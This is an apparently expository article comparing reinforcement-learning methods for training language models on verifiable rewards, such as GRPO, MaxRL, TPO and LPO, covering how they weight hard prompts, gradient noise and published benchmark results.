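| Pass rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
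| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

On the hard prompt, the updates are in the ratio 0.01 to 0.1 to 1. The factor 1/p roughly cancels the shrinking softmax gradient, so a prompt keeps getting a full-sized update however rarely the model solves it. In the last row, GRPO gives a prompt solved 99% of the time the same size update as one solved 1% of the time, while MaxRL gives it a very small one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that GRPO's extra weight on very easy prompts contributes to falling pass@k when a dataset contains many of them.

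With groups of 16, the three updates at a 1% pass rate are about 0.010, 0.037 (GRPO) and 0.14 (MaxRL). MaxRL's update is now less than four times GRPO's, down from ten times, because 85% of the groups contain no success and weighting successes differently can't help in those groups.

### Does the choice matter if the optimum is the same?

A possible objection is that a model that solved every prompt every time would be optimal under all these methods, and Davis and Recht's theorem gives no reason to prefer one function over another. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) notes that the theorem leaves open which function to prefer in practice, although it also describes Davis and Recht as advocating the logarithm.

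One reply is that real models do not reach the shared optimum. Suppose a model has the capacity either to raise prompt A from 50% to 60% or to raise prompt B from 1% to 2%. Raising A gives the larger gain in average pass rate (0.10 against 0.01) and in GRPO's arcsine function (0.20 against 0.08), but raising B gives the larger gain in the logarithm (0.69 against 0.18). A is the better choice for a user who gets one attempt. For someone who can make 100 attempts and check each one, A is almost certain to be solved already, while B's chance of success would rise from 63% to 87%. The designer therefore has to know how many attempts the model will get.

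The other reply concerns speed. In the one-score model above, we can work out how long each method takes to raise the pass rate, in arbitrary units and with the same step size for all:

| Method | From 1% to 50% | From 50% to 99% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 108 | 108 | 216 |
| GRPO | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| MaxRL | 6 | 103 | 108 |

MaxRL raises the success rate on a hard prompt to 50% more than three times as fast as GRPO, but then takes five times as long as GRPO to perfect the answers. Which method is faster depends on the prompt's initial success rate and how reliable its answers need to be.

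Heckel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by deriving the best weight. In their model, each step updates the policy with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous one, and the pass rate p grows at the rate p(1−p)w(p)/β. The time to climb from one pass rate to another is the integral of β/(p(1−p)w(p)) over that range. Larger weights always shorten this time, so Heckel and colleagues compare only weights with the same total, the integral of w(p). Under that constraint, the time is shortest when w(p) is proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is GRPO's weight.

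They then account for sampling. Finding a success at pass rate p takes about 1/p responses, so they multiply the time spent at that pass rate by 1/p. The best weight becomes 1/(p√(1−p)), which is close to MaxRL's 1/p on hard prompts. But this second step appears to count the groups that contain no success twice, because REINFORCE's average update already takes them into account.

### What the MaxRL experiments found

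The researchers first tested MaxRL on a task where exact cross-entropy training is possible. They trained an image classifier from random weights on ImageNet, rewarding it when a sampled label was right. With 1,000 classes, its pass rate started at about 0.1%. With REINFORCE, pass rates were still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps. GRPO did better with more samples, and MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training once it had about 1,024 samples per image.

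This confirms that the estimator approaches its intended objective, but it is weaker evidence about REINFORCE, which may have been taking very small steps. At a 0.1% pass rate, REINFORCE's weight is a thousandth of the cross-entropy weight, and the optimiser was stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale small gradients as Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does. The largest learning rate tested was only ten times the one used.

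In the next two tests, the models generated sequences. In the first, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes from a set of one million. After 9,000 steps, MaxRL with four responses per maze beat REINFORCE with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. In the second, a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model made 50 passes over the GSM8K training set, with 128 responses per problem. The table gives results for GSM8K and for a longer maze run with smaller batches. PKPO, by Walder and Karkhanis, trains directly on pass@k, here with k = 16.

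| Training | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 51.6% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, the methods differ by only a few points on a single attempt but by more than 30 points at 1,024 attempts. GRPO's maze results show what went wrong. Its pass@256 is barely above its pass@1, so the model solved almost every maze either nearly always or never, and it could learn nothing from either kind. During training, MaxRL found at least one correct response for more prompts, so it had more usable groups.

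That may also explain how MaxRL wins at pass@1, the measure that REINFORCE optimises. REINFORCE follows the gradient of the average pass rate, which is the direction that raises it fastest for one small step of a given length, so MaxRL's advantage must build up over many steps. This fits the GSM8K curves. GRPO and REINFORCE reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30, so a developer who stopped early would have preferred GRPO.

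The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, for 1,000 steps with 16 responses per problem. The four main benchmarks were AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. It also had higher pass@k than both the starting model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL matched GRPO's coverage with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples.

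Those savings are available only to someone who has a verifier at the time of use. Without one, a common approach is to sample many responses and take the most frequent answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, with 2,048 or 4,096 responses per problem, this gave:

| Model | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.3% | 7.0% | 69.8% | 18.8% |
| GRPO | 23.3% | 7.0% | 72.4% | 27.2% |
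| MaxRL | 26.7% | 14.0% | 74.0% | 28.7% |

MaxRL leads in every comparison, though its lead on AIME 2025 is one problem out of 30. The GRPO runs also had no KL penalty. In Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment, a KL penalty alone kept pass@256 at its starting level, so GRPO with a penalty would have been a stronger baseline for coverage.

The paper also suggests that MaxRL can create abilities that the starting model lacked. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the MaxRL model solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, while the starting model and the GRPO model each solved 23. On the three problems that only the MaxRL model solved, 15 of its 12,288 responses were correct, or about one in 800. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of these may be lucky guesses. The researchers also found that the other two models gave the 15 responses very low probability. But they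 compared them with incorrect responses written by the starting model, to which that model would naturally assign higher probability, so the comparison does not settle whether MaxRL created new abilities.

### When the extra weight helps

Heckel and colleagues tested several weightings, including Linear-R, whose advantages are the same as MaxRL's except in all-wrong groups. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. All methods raised its accuracy from about 2.5% to about 74% within 200 steps. GRPO and REINFORCE then levelled off, while Linear-R reached about 80% in three separate runs. At that stage, many prompts still had very low pass rates, and Linear-R was still giving them large updates.

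On GSM8K, with a Llama base model that started at 1.3%, the gain over GRPO was slight. There was no gain in two experiments with supervised fine-tuned models that started at about 30–40%. Heckel and colleagues conclude that extra weight on hard prompts helps mainly when training starts from scratch. But they measured only single attempts, and MaxRL's largest gains were at high k, so their null results do not rule out a benefit to coverage.

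Uniform-R, one of their failed weightings, uses w(p) = 1/(p(1−p)), which gives every mixed group an equally large update. It is as strong as Linear-R on hard prompts, but it is equally strong on easy ones, and it levelled off at 74% with GRPO. Reducing the weight of easy prompts therefore seems to be part of what works, but probably not all of it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tested a weight of 1/(2√p), which resembles GRPO's on hard prompts but does not rise again on easy ones. MaxRL beat it by about 20 points at pass@2048 on GSM8K.

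The successful weightings also push down every response in an all-wrong group, which could also have caused the puzzle result. One of them did worse without this penalty, although it still beat GRPO. The MaxRL paper reports the opposite, that skipping all-wrong groups worked better.

Yang (2026) reports a less favourable result in *ANCORA*, after training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write program specifications and code that provably meets them. Yang divides by the mean reward, as MaxRL does, but early exploratory runs showed no large or consistent difference from dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Yang says these runs were not a controlled comparison, and chose the mean for mathematical reasons, not because it gave better results. The main run started from a fine-tuned model with a 26.6% pass rate on the paper's main benchmark. If the exploratory runs started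 from a similar point, Heckel and colleagues' results suggest there would be little difference.

### The noise in a single success

At a 1% pass rate, 93% of the groups of 16 responses that contain any correct response contain exactly one. MaxRL multiplies that response's gradient by 15, which also reinforces any quirks in its wording or its route to the answer. If the response was correct by luck, or the verifier wrongly accepted it, it gets the same weight.

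Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, works out the cost in noise for a family of weights p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives REINFORCE and γ = 1 gives MaxRL, while larger values favour rare successes even more. Each method takes the average gradient of the correct responses and multiplies it by a factor that depends on K. For a group of 16 the factors are:

| γ | 1 success | 8 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (REINFORCE) | 0.06 | 0.50 |
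| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 1 (MaxRL) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

Averaging over K successful responses divides the variance of the gradient by K, and scaling the gradient by a factor multiplies its variance by the square of that factor. A group with one success therefore contributes one-eighth as much of this variance as a group with eight under REINFORCE, and eight times as much under MaxRL. REINFORCE gives the least weight to groups with the fewest successes, where the gradient estimate is least reliable. MaxRL loses that protection in exchange for learning more from hard prompts. The random variation in K is a second source of noise, and it also grows with γ on hard prompts.

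Zheng concludes that no single γ is best. The right value depends on which measure the designer wants to improve, how easily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and how much noise the run can tolerate. In this theoretical argument, MaxRL is one point on a scale and not inherently the right choice.

Larger groups reduce the problem. The MaxRL researchers found that noise fell relative to the size of the gradient as the group size N grew, for MaxRL as well as for GRPO and REINFORCE. Small-batch runs with only four responses per maze sometimes collapsed, and the researchers suspected noise was the cause. According to Yang, the damage can spread because the optimiser carries momentum from one step to the next, so a poor update from one lucky group can keep moving the model through later groups that provide no signal.

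### Other ways to shift the weight

F-GRPO, from Plyusov and colleagues, leaves GRPO's weight on hard prompts almost unchanged and reduces it on easy ones. It multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − p̂)^γ, where γ is a setting with a different role from Zheng's γ. At γ = 1, a group with one success in 16 keeps 94% of its update, and a group with 15 successes keeps 6%.

Their reason is that an update can raise the pass rate while making a rare correct method less likely. This can happen when a group has both correct and incorrect responses but none that use the rare method. Suppose the model solves a prompt half the time, but uses one particular correct method only 1% of the time. The chance of such a group is then 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. The risk is greatest at the intermediate sizes that developers have the compute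 to run, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare method. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with groups of eight, F-GRPO raised average pass@256 on maths benchmarks from 64.1% to 70.3%. The same factor added about three points each to DAPO and CISPO, two GRPO variants, without lowering pass@1.

Training directly on pass@k makes the weight k(1−p)^(k−1). For k = 16, this is 13.8 at a pass rate of 1%, close to MaxRL's 14 with groups of 16. At 10% it is 3.3, compared with MaxRL's 7.9, and at 50% it is 0.0005, compared with 2. Once a prompt is likely to yield at least one success in 16 attempts, further improvement on it barely raises pass@16. MaxRL mixes all the pass@k objectives, so it keeps more weight on these prompts and doesn't require the designer to choose k. On GSM8K, it beat PKPO by 60.3% to 53.6% at pass@16, the measure PKPO was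 trained on. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, MaxRL matched or beat PKPO at k = 4, 8 and 16, and led most clearly on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME.

The weights only partly explain PKPO's results. Solving each maze a third of the time would nearly satisfy PKPO's objective, but the trained model solved about three-quarters of the mazes almost every time and the rest almost never.

ByteDance's VAPO supplements its reinforcement learning loss with a term that directly raises the likelihood of correct responses, as supervised training would. This resembles MaxRL's average over successes, but the two are equivalent only if VAPO averages the term separately for each prompt. If it pools all the correct responses in a batch, a prompt with eight successes gets eight times the weight of a prompt with one, and the term doesn't favour hard prompts over easy ones.

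MaxRL's derivation requires rewards of 0 or 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded rewards by treating every possible threshold as a separate pass mark. For rewards between 0 and 1, the objective is the average, over all thresholds, of the log-probability that a response scores above the threshold. With 0/1 rewards, scoring above any threshold just means being correct, so the objective reduces to log p.

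To estimate the gradient, the method divides the credit for each threshold equally among the responses that exceed it. If four responses have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, three of them exceed every threshold below 0.2, so each gets 0.2/3, or about 0.07. Only the best response exceeds the thresholds between 0.2 and 1, so it gets another 0.8, for a total of about 0.87. It therefore gets 13 times as much credit as each response with a reward of 0.2, although its reward is only five times as large.

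The difference was largest when a safe, mediocre response was available. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make C++ programs run faster. A correct rewrite earned its speed-up factor and an incorrect one earned nothing, so copying the input unchanged earned a reliable 1. The model learned to copy when trained with either GRPO or REINFORCE. More than 98% of its outputs were then correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. With Tail-Likelihood RL, the model reached an average reward of 2.92 during training, and its best of 1,024 attempts on test programs ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average. A larger share of its individual rewrites were wrong, which is acceptable when a test suite can reject them.

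## What is gained by fitting the model to an explicit target?

An advantage determines whether training raises or lowers a response's probability, and how strongly, but not where that probability should end up. How far it moves depends on the learning rate, the clipping range and the number of gradient steps. Target Policy Optimization (TPO), which Kaddour proposed in April 2026, first computes the probabilities that the sampled responses should have relative to each other, then trains the policy to match them.

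### The target and the loss

TPO works only with the N responses in a group. Let sᵢ be response i's share of the group, meaning its probability under the policy divided by the total probability of all N responses. Write sᵢ(old) for that share at the time of sampling, and uᵢ for the standardised reward, which is the same number as GRPO's advantage. The target is

**qᵢ = sᵢ(old) exp(uᵢ/η) / Σⱼ sⱼ(old) exp(uⱼ/η),**

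where the temperature η is normally 1. This is a tilted distribution restricted to the group, with the latest policy in place of the reference model. The loss is the cross-entropy

−Σ qᵢ log sᵢ,

with q held fixed. Its derivative with respect to the log-probability of response i is sᵢ − qᵢ, so a gradient step pushes that response with strength qᵢ − sᵢ.

When one of eight equally likely responses is correct, the standardised rewards are +2.65 for the correct response and −0.38 for each of the others, a gap of 3.02. Since exp(3.02) is about 20.6, the target raises the correct response's share from 12.5% to 20.6/(20.6 + 7), or about 75%, and lowers each incorrect response's share from 12.5% to 3.6%.

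The push on the correct response starts at 0.62. It falls to 0.25 when the share reaches 50% and to zero at 75%. If a large step carries the share to 90%, the push becomes −0.15. Under GRPO, the correct response would keep its advantage of +2.65 through every gradient step on the batch, until clipping took effect.

The 75% is a share of the group's probability, not a pass rate. The eight responses may together hold a tiny fraction of the policy's probability, so the pass rate rises only if training on them also makes similar correct responses more likely. Because the loss depends only on ratios within the group, the policy could meet the target while all eight responses lost probability to unsampled ones, as can happen with DPO. Unlike DPO on verified pairs, TPO has a finite stopping point. In a group of two with one correct response, training stops once the odds in favour of the correct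 one have grown by a factor of e², about 7.4.

### How the target changes with the group

A designer who aims for the ordinary tilted distribution has to choose the ratio Δ/β. In TPO, standardising makes that choice automatically, because the size of the reward cancels out, as it does in GRPO. For a single correct response among equally likely ones, the target becomes sharper as the group grows:

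| Group size | Standardised gap | Share before | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.31 | 25% | 77% |
| 8 | 3.02 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 16 | 4.13 | 6.3% | 81% |
| 32 | 5.75 | 3.1% | 91% |
| 64 | 8.06 | 1.6% | 98% |

In a group of 64, one response that reached its answer by luck would get nearly the whole target. Raising η reduces this concentration. On a small sequence task, Kaddour found that η values from 0.25 to 2 all brought the error to 1% within 141 steps, while η = 4 took 260. Kaddour acknowledges that standardising can still magnify trivial differences in reward.

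The target also changes how much each prompt counts. With equally likely responses, the first gradient step on a group is a multiple of D, the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. For groups of eight, the multiples are:

| Correct responses, of 8 | TPO | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

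TPO gives the most weight to groups with few successes, much as MaxRL does. Some of its gains on hard prompts may therefore come from this weighting rather than from having a stopping point. Kaddour compared TPO with GRPO and PPO but not with MaxRL, so the original experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

### Small tasks where the reward is rare

Kaddour began with *bandits*, tasks in which the policy makes one choice and gets a reward. With 100 possible actions, one of them correct, GRPO and plain policy gradient stalled at about 1% error, while TPO kept improving. DG, a method by Osband that scales each update according to how surprising the action was, also kept improving.

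A second test had 100 separate problems with ten actions each, and used exact gradients to rule out sampling noise. In this setting, the methods' updates on a given problem all point in the same direction and differ only in strength. At a 10% pass rate (the chance of choosing correctly), the strength is 0.73 for TPO, 0.33 for GRPO and 0.09 for DG. Supervised cross-entropy training, which has a strength of 1 at every pass rate, learned fastest, and TPO came closest to it. By the same formulas, TPO's update is about twice as strong as GRPO's at a 1% pass rate but weaker below roughly 0.15%.

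The test most relevant to rare successes used a small transformer that had to output a string of binary tokens in reverse. It earned a reward only if the whole string was right. A random policy gets a ten-token string right once in 1,024 attempts, so a batch of 100 prompts with eight responses each contains fewer than one success on average. These are the error rates after 2,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs:

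| Training | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| GRPO without it | 66.6% | 92.5% | over 95% | over 95% |
| PPO | 12.0% | 26.3% | 90.6% | over 95% |
| DG | 33.8% | 58.8% | over 95% | over 95% |

PPO and DG sample one response per prompt, so they used an eighth as many responses as the other methods. Kaddour ran a second comparison with equal numbers of responses, and TPO still did best at every length. In that comparison, its error on ten tokens was 19.0%, against 48.7% for GRPO, so the size of TPO's lead is less certain than the fact that it leads.

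Two ablations were run on the ten-token task. One removed the old shares sᵢ(old) from the target. The other removed the target and used the standardised rewards as ordinary advantages. Both ended above 99% error. The first result makes sense because a target without the old shares requires all the incorrect responses in a group to become equally likely, which has nothing to do with solving the task. The second is weaker evidence for targets than it looks, because the runs took several gradient steps per batch and the version without a target had nothing to limit how far the policy moved. GRPO, which did have a limit, ended at 50.4% error.

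The number of passes over each batch matters for the same reason. With strings of eight tokens and groups of 32, TPO's final error stayed below 2.3% whether it made one pass or sixteen. GRPO's was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. A well-tuned GRPO run can therefore come close to TPO on this task, but TPO needs much less tuning.

### Why removing uniform groups hurt GRPO

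At the start of the eight-token task, about 90% of the groups of 32 responses contain no success. When Kaddour removed such groups from the GRPO loss, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%, even though their advantages are all zero and removing them should have been harmless.

The KL penalty explains this. Here it measured the distance from the policy that had sampled the batch, which is zero on the first pass. By the later passes, the groups with a success have moved the policy, and the penalty on the all-wrong groups pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour. Removing the all-wrong groups removed most of this pull. TPO has a similar effect built in, because the target for an all-wrong group is the old shares, and the loss penalizes any change in them.

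This argument against skipping all-wrong groups does not apply when a developer takes one gradient step per batch and uses no KL penalty, because those groups then contribute no gradient.

### The language-model runs

Kaddour also trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 16 responses per prompt. On GSM8K, TPO brought the Qwen model to 50% accuracy about ten steps before GRPO did, but both methods ended at about 85–87%.

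The gap was much larger on graph colouring, where the model must colour the nodes of a network so that no two neighbours match. The Qwen model's score stayed near zero for 300 steps under GRPO but reached about 0.96 under TPO. The distilled model learned under both methods, scoring about 0.81 with GRPO and 0.96 with TPO. Knights & Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, showed the same pattern.

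These runs fit the idea that a target helps most when successes are rare, but they have two weaknesses. The scores on the two harder tasks come from training problems, not held-out ones. Kaddour also used a KL penalty only on GSM8K, so GRPO ran on the harder tasks without the component that had kept it stable on token reversal. Many developers omit the penalty, so the comparison is realistic, but GRPO might not have failed on graph colouring with the penalty included. Kaddour's released code covers the bandits and the sequence tasks and does not list the language-model runs.

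Kaddour names the scale of the evaluation as a limitation. It used two models, both with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and only three language tasks, none as hard as MATH or AIME.

### Older methods that reweight and then fit

The idea of building a better distribution and then fitting the policy to it is much older than language-model training. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS), Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010) limited how much information each policy update could lose and derived an exact update under that limit. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO, 2018) alternates between finding the distribution over actions with the highest predicted reward within a set KL divergence of the old policy and fitting the policy to that distribution by weighted supervised learning, with a second KL limit for stability.

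MPO needs a learned network to predict the reward of each action, much like the critic in PPO. TPO doesn't, because the verifier has already scored every response in the group and the target is a simple formula over N numbers.

*REBEL* (2024) replaces the target distribution with a regression on reward differences. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, its loss can be written as

(h − (r(y) − r(y′))/β)²,

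where h is the gap between their log-probability ratios, measured from the latest policy. For a correct and an incorrect response, this is IPO's loss with a target gap of Δ/β. For two incorrect responses the target gap is zero, so the loss keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. Like TPO, the method has a definite stopping point and needs neither clipping nor a critic. The designer still has to choose the reward gap, since nothing standardises it.

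MPO's fitting method does not work well for groups of responses. It minimises −Σ qᵢ log π(yᵢ), using each response's full probability instead of its share of the group. This pushes up the probability of every response, including the incorrect ones, so when a whole group is wrong, the policy trains on all of its mistakes. Qu, Wang and colleagues tried this on MATH with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), and performance dropped severely.

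*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own samples with equal weight. The average update is zero, but under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, random variation in the samples still lowers the policy's expected entropy. MPO's loss trains the model this way on a group whose responses are all wrong. With TPO's loss, such a group produces no update on the first step, although noise from the mixed groups can still accumulate.

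### A later test on larger models

Qu and colleagues' method, Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO), is similar to TPO but corrects one weakness. TPO's target weights each response by its probability, even though sampling already favours the more likely responses. Suppose the correct response in a group of eight is 1,000 times less likely than each of the others. Its share of the group's total probability is then 0.014% and its target share only 0.29%, so the push on it is 0.003, compared with 0.62 if all eight were equally likely. The probabilities of long responses can easily differ by more than a factor of 1,000. LPO divides each response's probability by its probability at the time of sampling, so every response starts with a share of 1/N.

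The researchers paired LPO with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL in turn, setting its temperature each time to match the scaling in the other method's advantages. They used groups of eight, took two gradient steps per batch and dropped the KL penalty. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained on MATH:

| Method | Average pass@1, original | Average pass@1, LPO | Average pass@k, original | Average pass@k, LPO |
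|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.6% | 50.3% | 54.5% | 58.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 49.1% | 49.5% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| MaxRL | 48.6% | 50.5% | 58.2% | 63.1% |

The pass@1 averages cover six maths benchmarks. The pass@k averages cover the four on which the researchers drew several responses per problem, with k at 4 or 32. The untrained model scored 33.3% on pass@1 and 50.0% on pass@k. LPO also raised pass@1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points in all three pairings on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In a larger run, with a 14-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 problems, LPO needed 70 steps to match the best performance GRPO reached in 200.

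The benefit therefore extends beyond the small models that Kaddour tested, but on standard maths benchmarks it is only a few points, and the researchers give no error bars for these averages. The difference is much smaller than on graph colouring, where only one of the two methods learned the task.

Another of their experiments helps explain where the gain comes from. The table's version of LPO minimises KL(q ‖ s), as TPO does. Qu and colleagues prove that a version minimising the opposite direction, KL(s ‖ q), has exactly GRPO's gradient on the first step after sampling. When they took only one step per batch on arithmetic puzzles, that version's training curves were practically indistinguishable from GRPO's, while the version minimising KL(q ‖ s) still learned faster early on and ended with higher pass@k. The different weighting of responses and groups can explain this gap, but a stopping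 point can't, because training built a new target after every step. The difference in weighting remains when the temperature is matched, so it probably also explains part of LPO's lead in the main comparison.

### Responses that nobody sampled

A target over a group of responses can only redistribute probability among them. If all the responses are wrong, the model can't learn from TPO how to answer that prompt.

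Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, calculate how much missing responses lower the achievable KL-penalised reward when training uses one fixed set of samples from the reference model. Let m be the probability that the tilted distribution gives to the responses in the set. A policy confined to those responses falls short of the best KL-penalised reward by at least β log(1/m). More passes over the data can't reduce this minimum shortfall, because they don't change m. To include correct responses that the reference model produces with a small probability p, the set needs on the order of 1/p samples.

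Sampling again from the improved policy can fill some of the gaps. In single runs with Qwen models, Shu and colleagues found that the gains from training on a fixed set levelled off and that fresh samples brought further gains. TPO draws fresh samples for every batch, but on the hardest prompts nearly all of its groups would still contain only wrong responses.

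## What should wrong, partly right and withheld answers earn?

A group of 16 responses to a hard prompt may contain one success and fifteen failures. Some failures may be far from correct, some nearly right, and some may be admissions that the model can't solve the problem. A 0/1 reward gives all fifteen a 0. Designers have tried penalizing mistakes more heavily, giving partial credit, and scoring a declined answer above a wrong one.

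### Learning only from mistakes

A model can learn from incorrect responses alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 MATH problems with eight responses per problem. One run used only the correct responses, with a reward of 1. Another used only the incorrect ones, with a reward of −1. A third used both but gave correct responses a tenth of the weight.

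| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, correct ones at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The model trained only on its wrong answers nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and kept its coverage on MATH, where the model trained only on its correct answers lost almost six points of coverage. On AIME, the last three rows differ by one or two problems out of 30 at pass@256.

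Probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the total probability of the wrong responses raises the pass rate by the same amount. With responses sampled from the current model and no sampling noise, REINFORCE would follow the same gradient whether it used only the successes or only the failures. The differences in the table must come from noise and from details of the runs, such as dividing by response length and taking several gradient steps per batch.

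The noise in each source depends on the pass rate. Training on successes uses a share p of the responses, and training on failures uses 1 − p. If the individual gradients are about equally long, the variance of each estimate is roughly proportional to its share. At a pass rate of 63%, failures are the less noisy source. At 1%, the estimate from failures has about 99 times the variance of the estimate from successes for the same expected update. Zhu and colleagues' main result comes from a model that was usually right on its training task, so it may not carry over to prompts where success is rare.

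### Why ruling out one mistake helps so little

Suppose a model considers 100 answers equally likely and one of them is correct. Ruling out one wrong answer raises the pass rate from 1% to 1.01%, and ruling out sixteen raises it to 1.19%. Finding the correct answer removes 6.6 bits of uncertainty, while ruling out one wrong answer removes about 0.015. There are far more complete responses than answers, so ruling out one response usually removes even less.

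The probability taken from a mistake also tends to go to whatever was already most likely. Zhu and colleagues show that penalising a sampled token with probability π lowers its score in proportion to π(1−π), and raises every other token's score in proportion to π times that token's own probability. Suppose the model gives 80% to one wrong token, 10% to another wrong token and 1% to the right one, with the rest spread thinly. If the sampled response contains the 10% token, a step of size 1 lowers that token's score by 0.09, raises the 80% token's by 0.08 and raises the right token's by only 0.001. The 80% token rises to 82%, and the right token falls to about 0.95%. On average, the update still raises the right token's probability, because the model samples the 80% token more often and penalising that one makes the right token more likely.

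Zhu and colleagues see this redistribution as a strength because it preserves what the model knows. It works well when the model's next choice is often right. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its "thinking" mode off, learning only from mistakes raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it already achieved with thinking on. The model already had the ability that training uncovered, and they acknowledge that their experiments concentrate on Qwen models, which are already strong reasoners.

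Some mistakes are more informative than others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions influenced training more than other wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong responses with plausible reasoning. A nearly correct response narrows the search if training can locate the faulty step, but a single advantage for the whole response penalises the good steps too.

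One way to locate the fault is to weight each token by how sensitive the final answer is to it, as Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) do in *GRAIL*. They tried these weights on different parts of the group and averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks:

| Where the token weights apply | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Correct responses only | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Wrong responses only | 58.9% | 62.0% |
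| All responses | 58.2% | 58.8% |

Pala and colleagues conclude that penalties are especially useful for correcting flawed reasoning, but their results don't show that wrong responses should get more weight overall. Every run in the table both rewarded successes and penalised failures, and the runs differed in which tokens got the most weight. The method also gives the tokens of the final answer five times the neutral weight, so part of the gain may come from penalising wrong answers rather than faulty steps.

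### How much weight mistakes should get

When Zhu and colleagues trained on mistakes alone, performance declined after hundreds of gradient steps. It did not when they also trained on correct responses at a tenth of the weight. A designer can't get this effect in GRPO by setting the rewards to 0.1 and −1, because standardising them produces the usual advantages. The designer has to apply the weights to the advantages after standardising.

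In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Extra weight on failures sped up early learning and kept the output varied. Later the reward fell, pass@100 dropped and GRPO caught up. They argue that this happens because correct programs resemble each other while failures have little in common. When training adds up many unrelated failures, most of their effects cancel, leaving mainly a general push against tokens that aren't code. The model then keeps changing in that one direction and learns little else.

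Giving successes extra weight has the opposite drawback, because it quickly narrows the range of responses. The narrowing is slower when successes are few, so Decugis and colleagues advise favouring successes only at low pass rates and giving failures extra weight only late in training. For hard prompts, this advice is nearly the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues' table seems to support.

The balance also depends on how old the responses are. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues studied training on responses from an earlier copy of the policy in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their advantage is the reward minus an adjustable baseline V. With 0/1 rewards, V = 0 uses only successes and V = 1 uses only failures. V doesn't change the average update when responses are fresh, but it does when they are old. The current policy may no longer make the old policy's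 mistakes, so it has less to learn from them.

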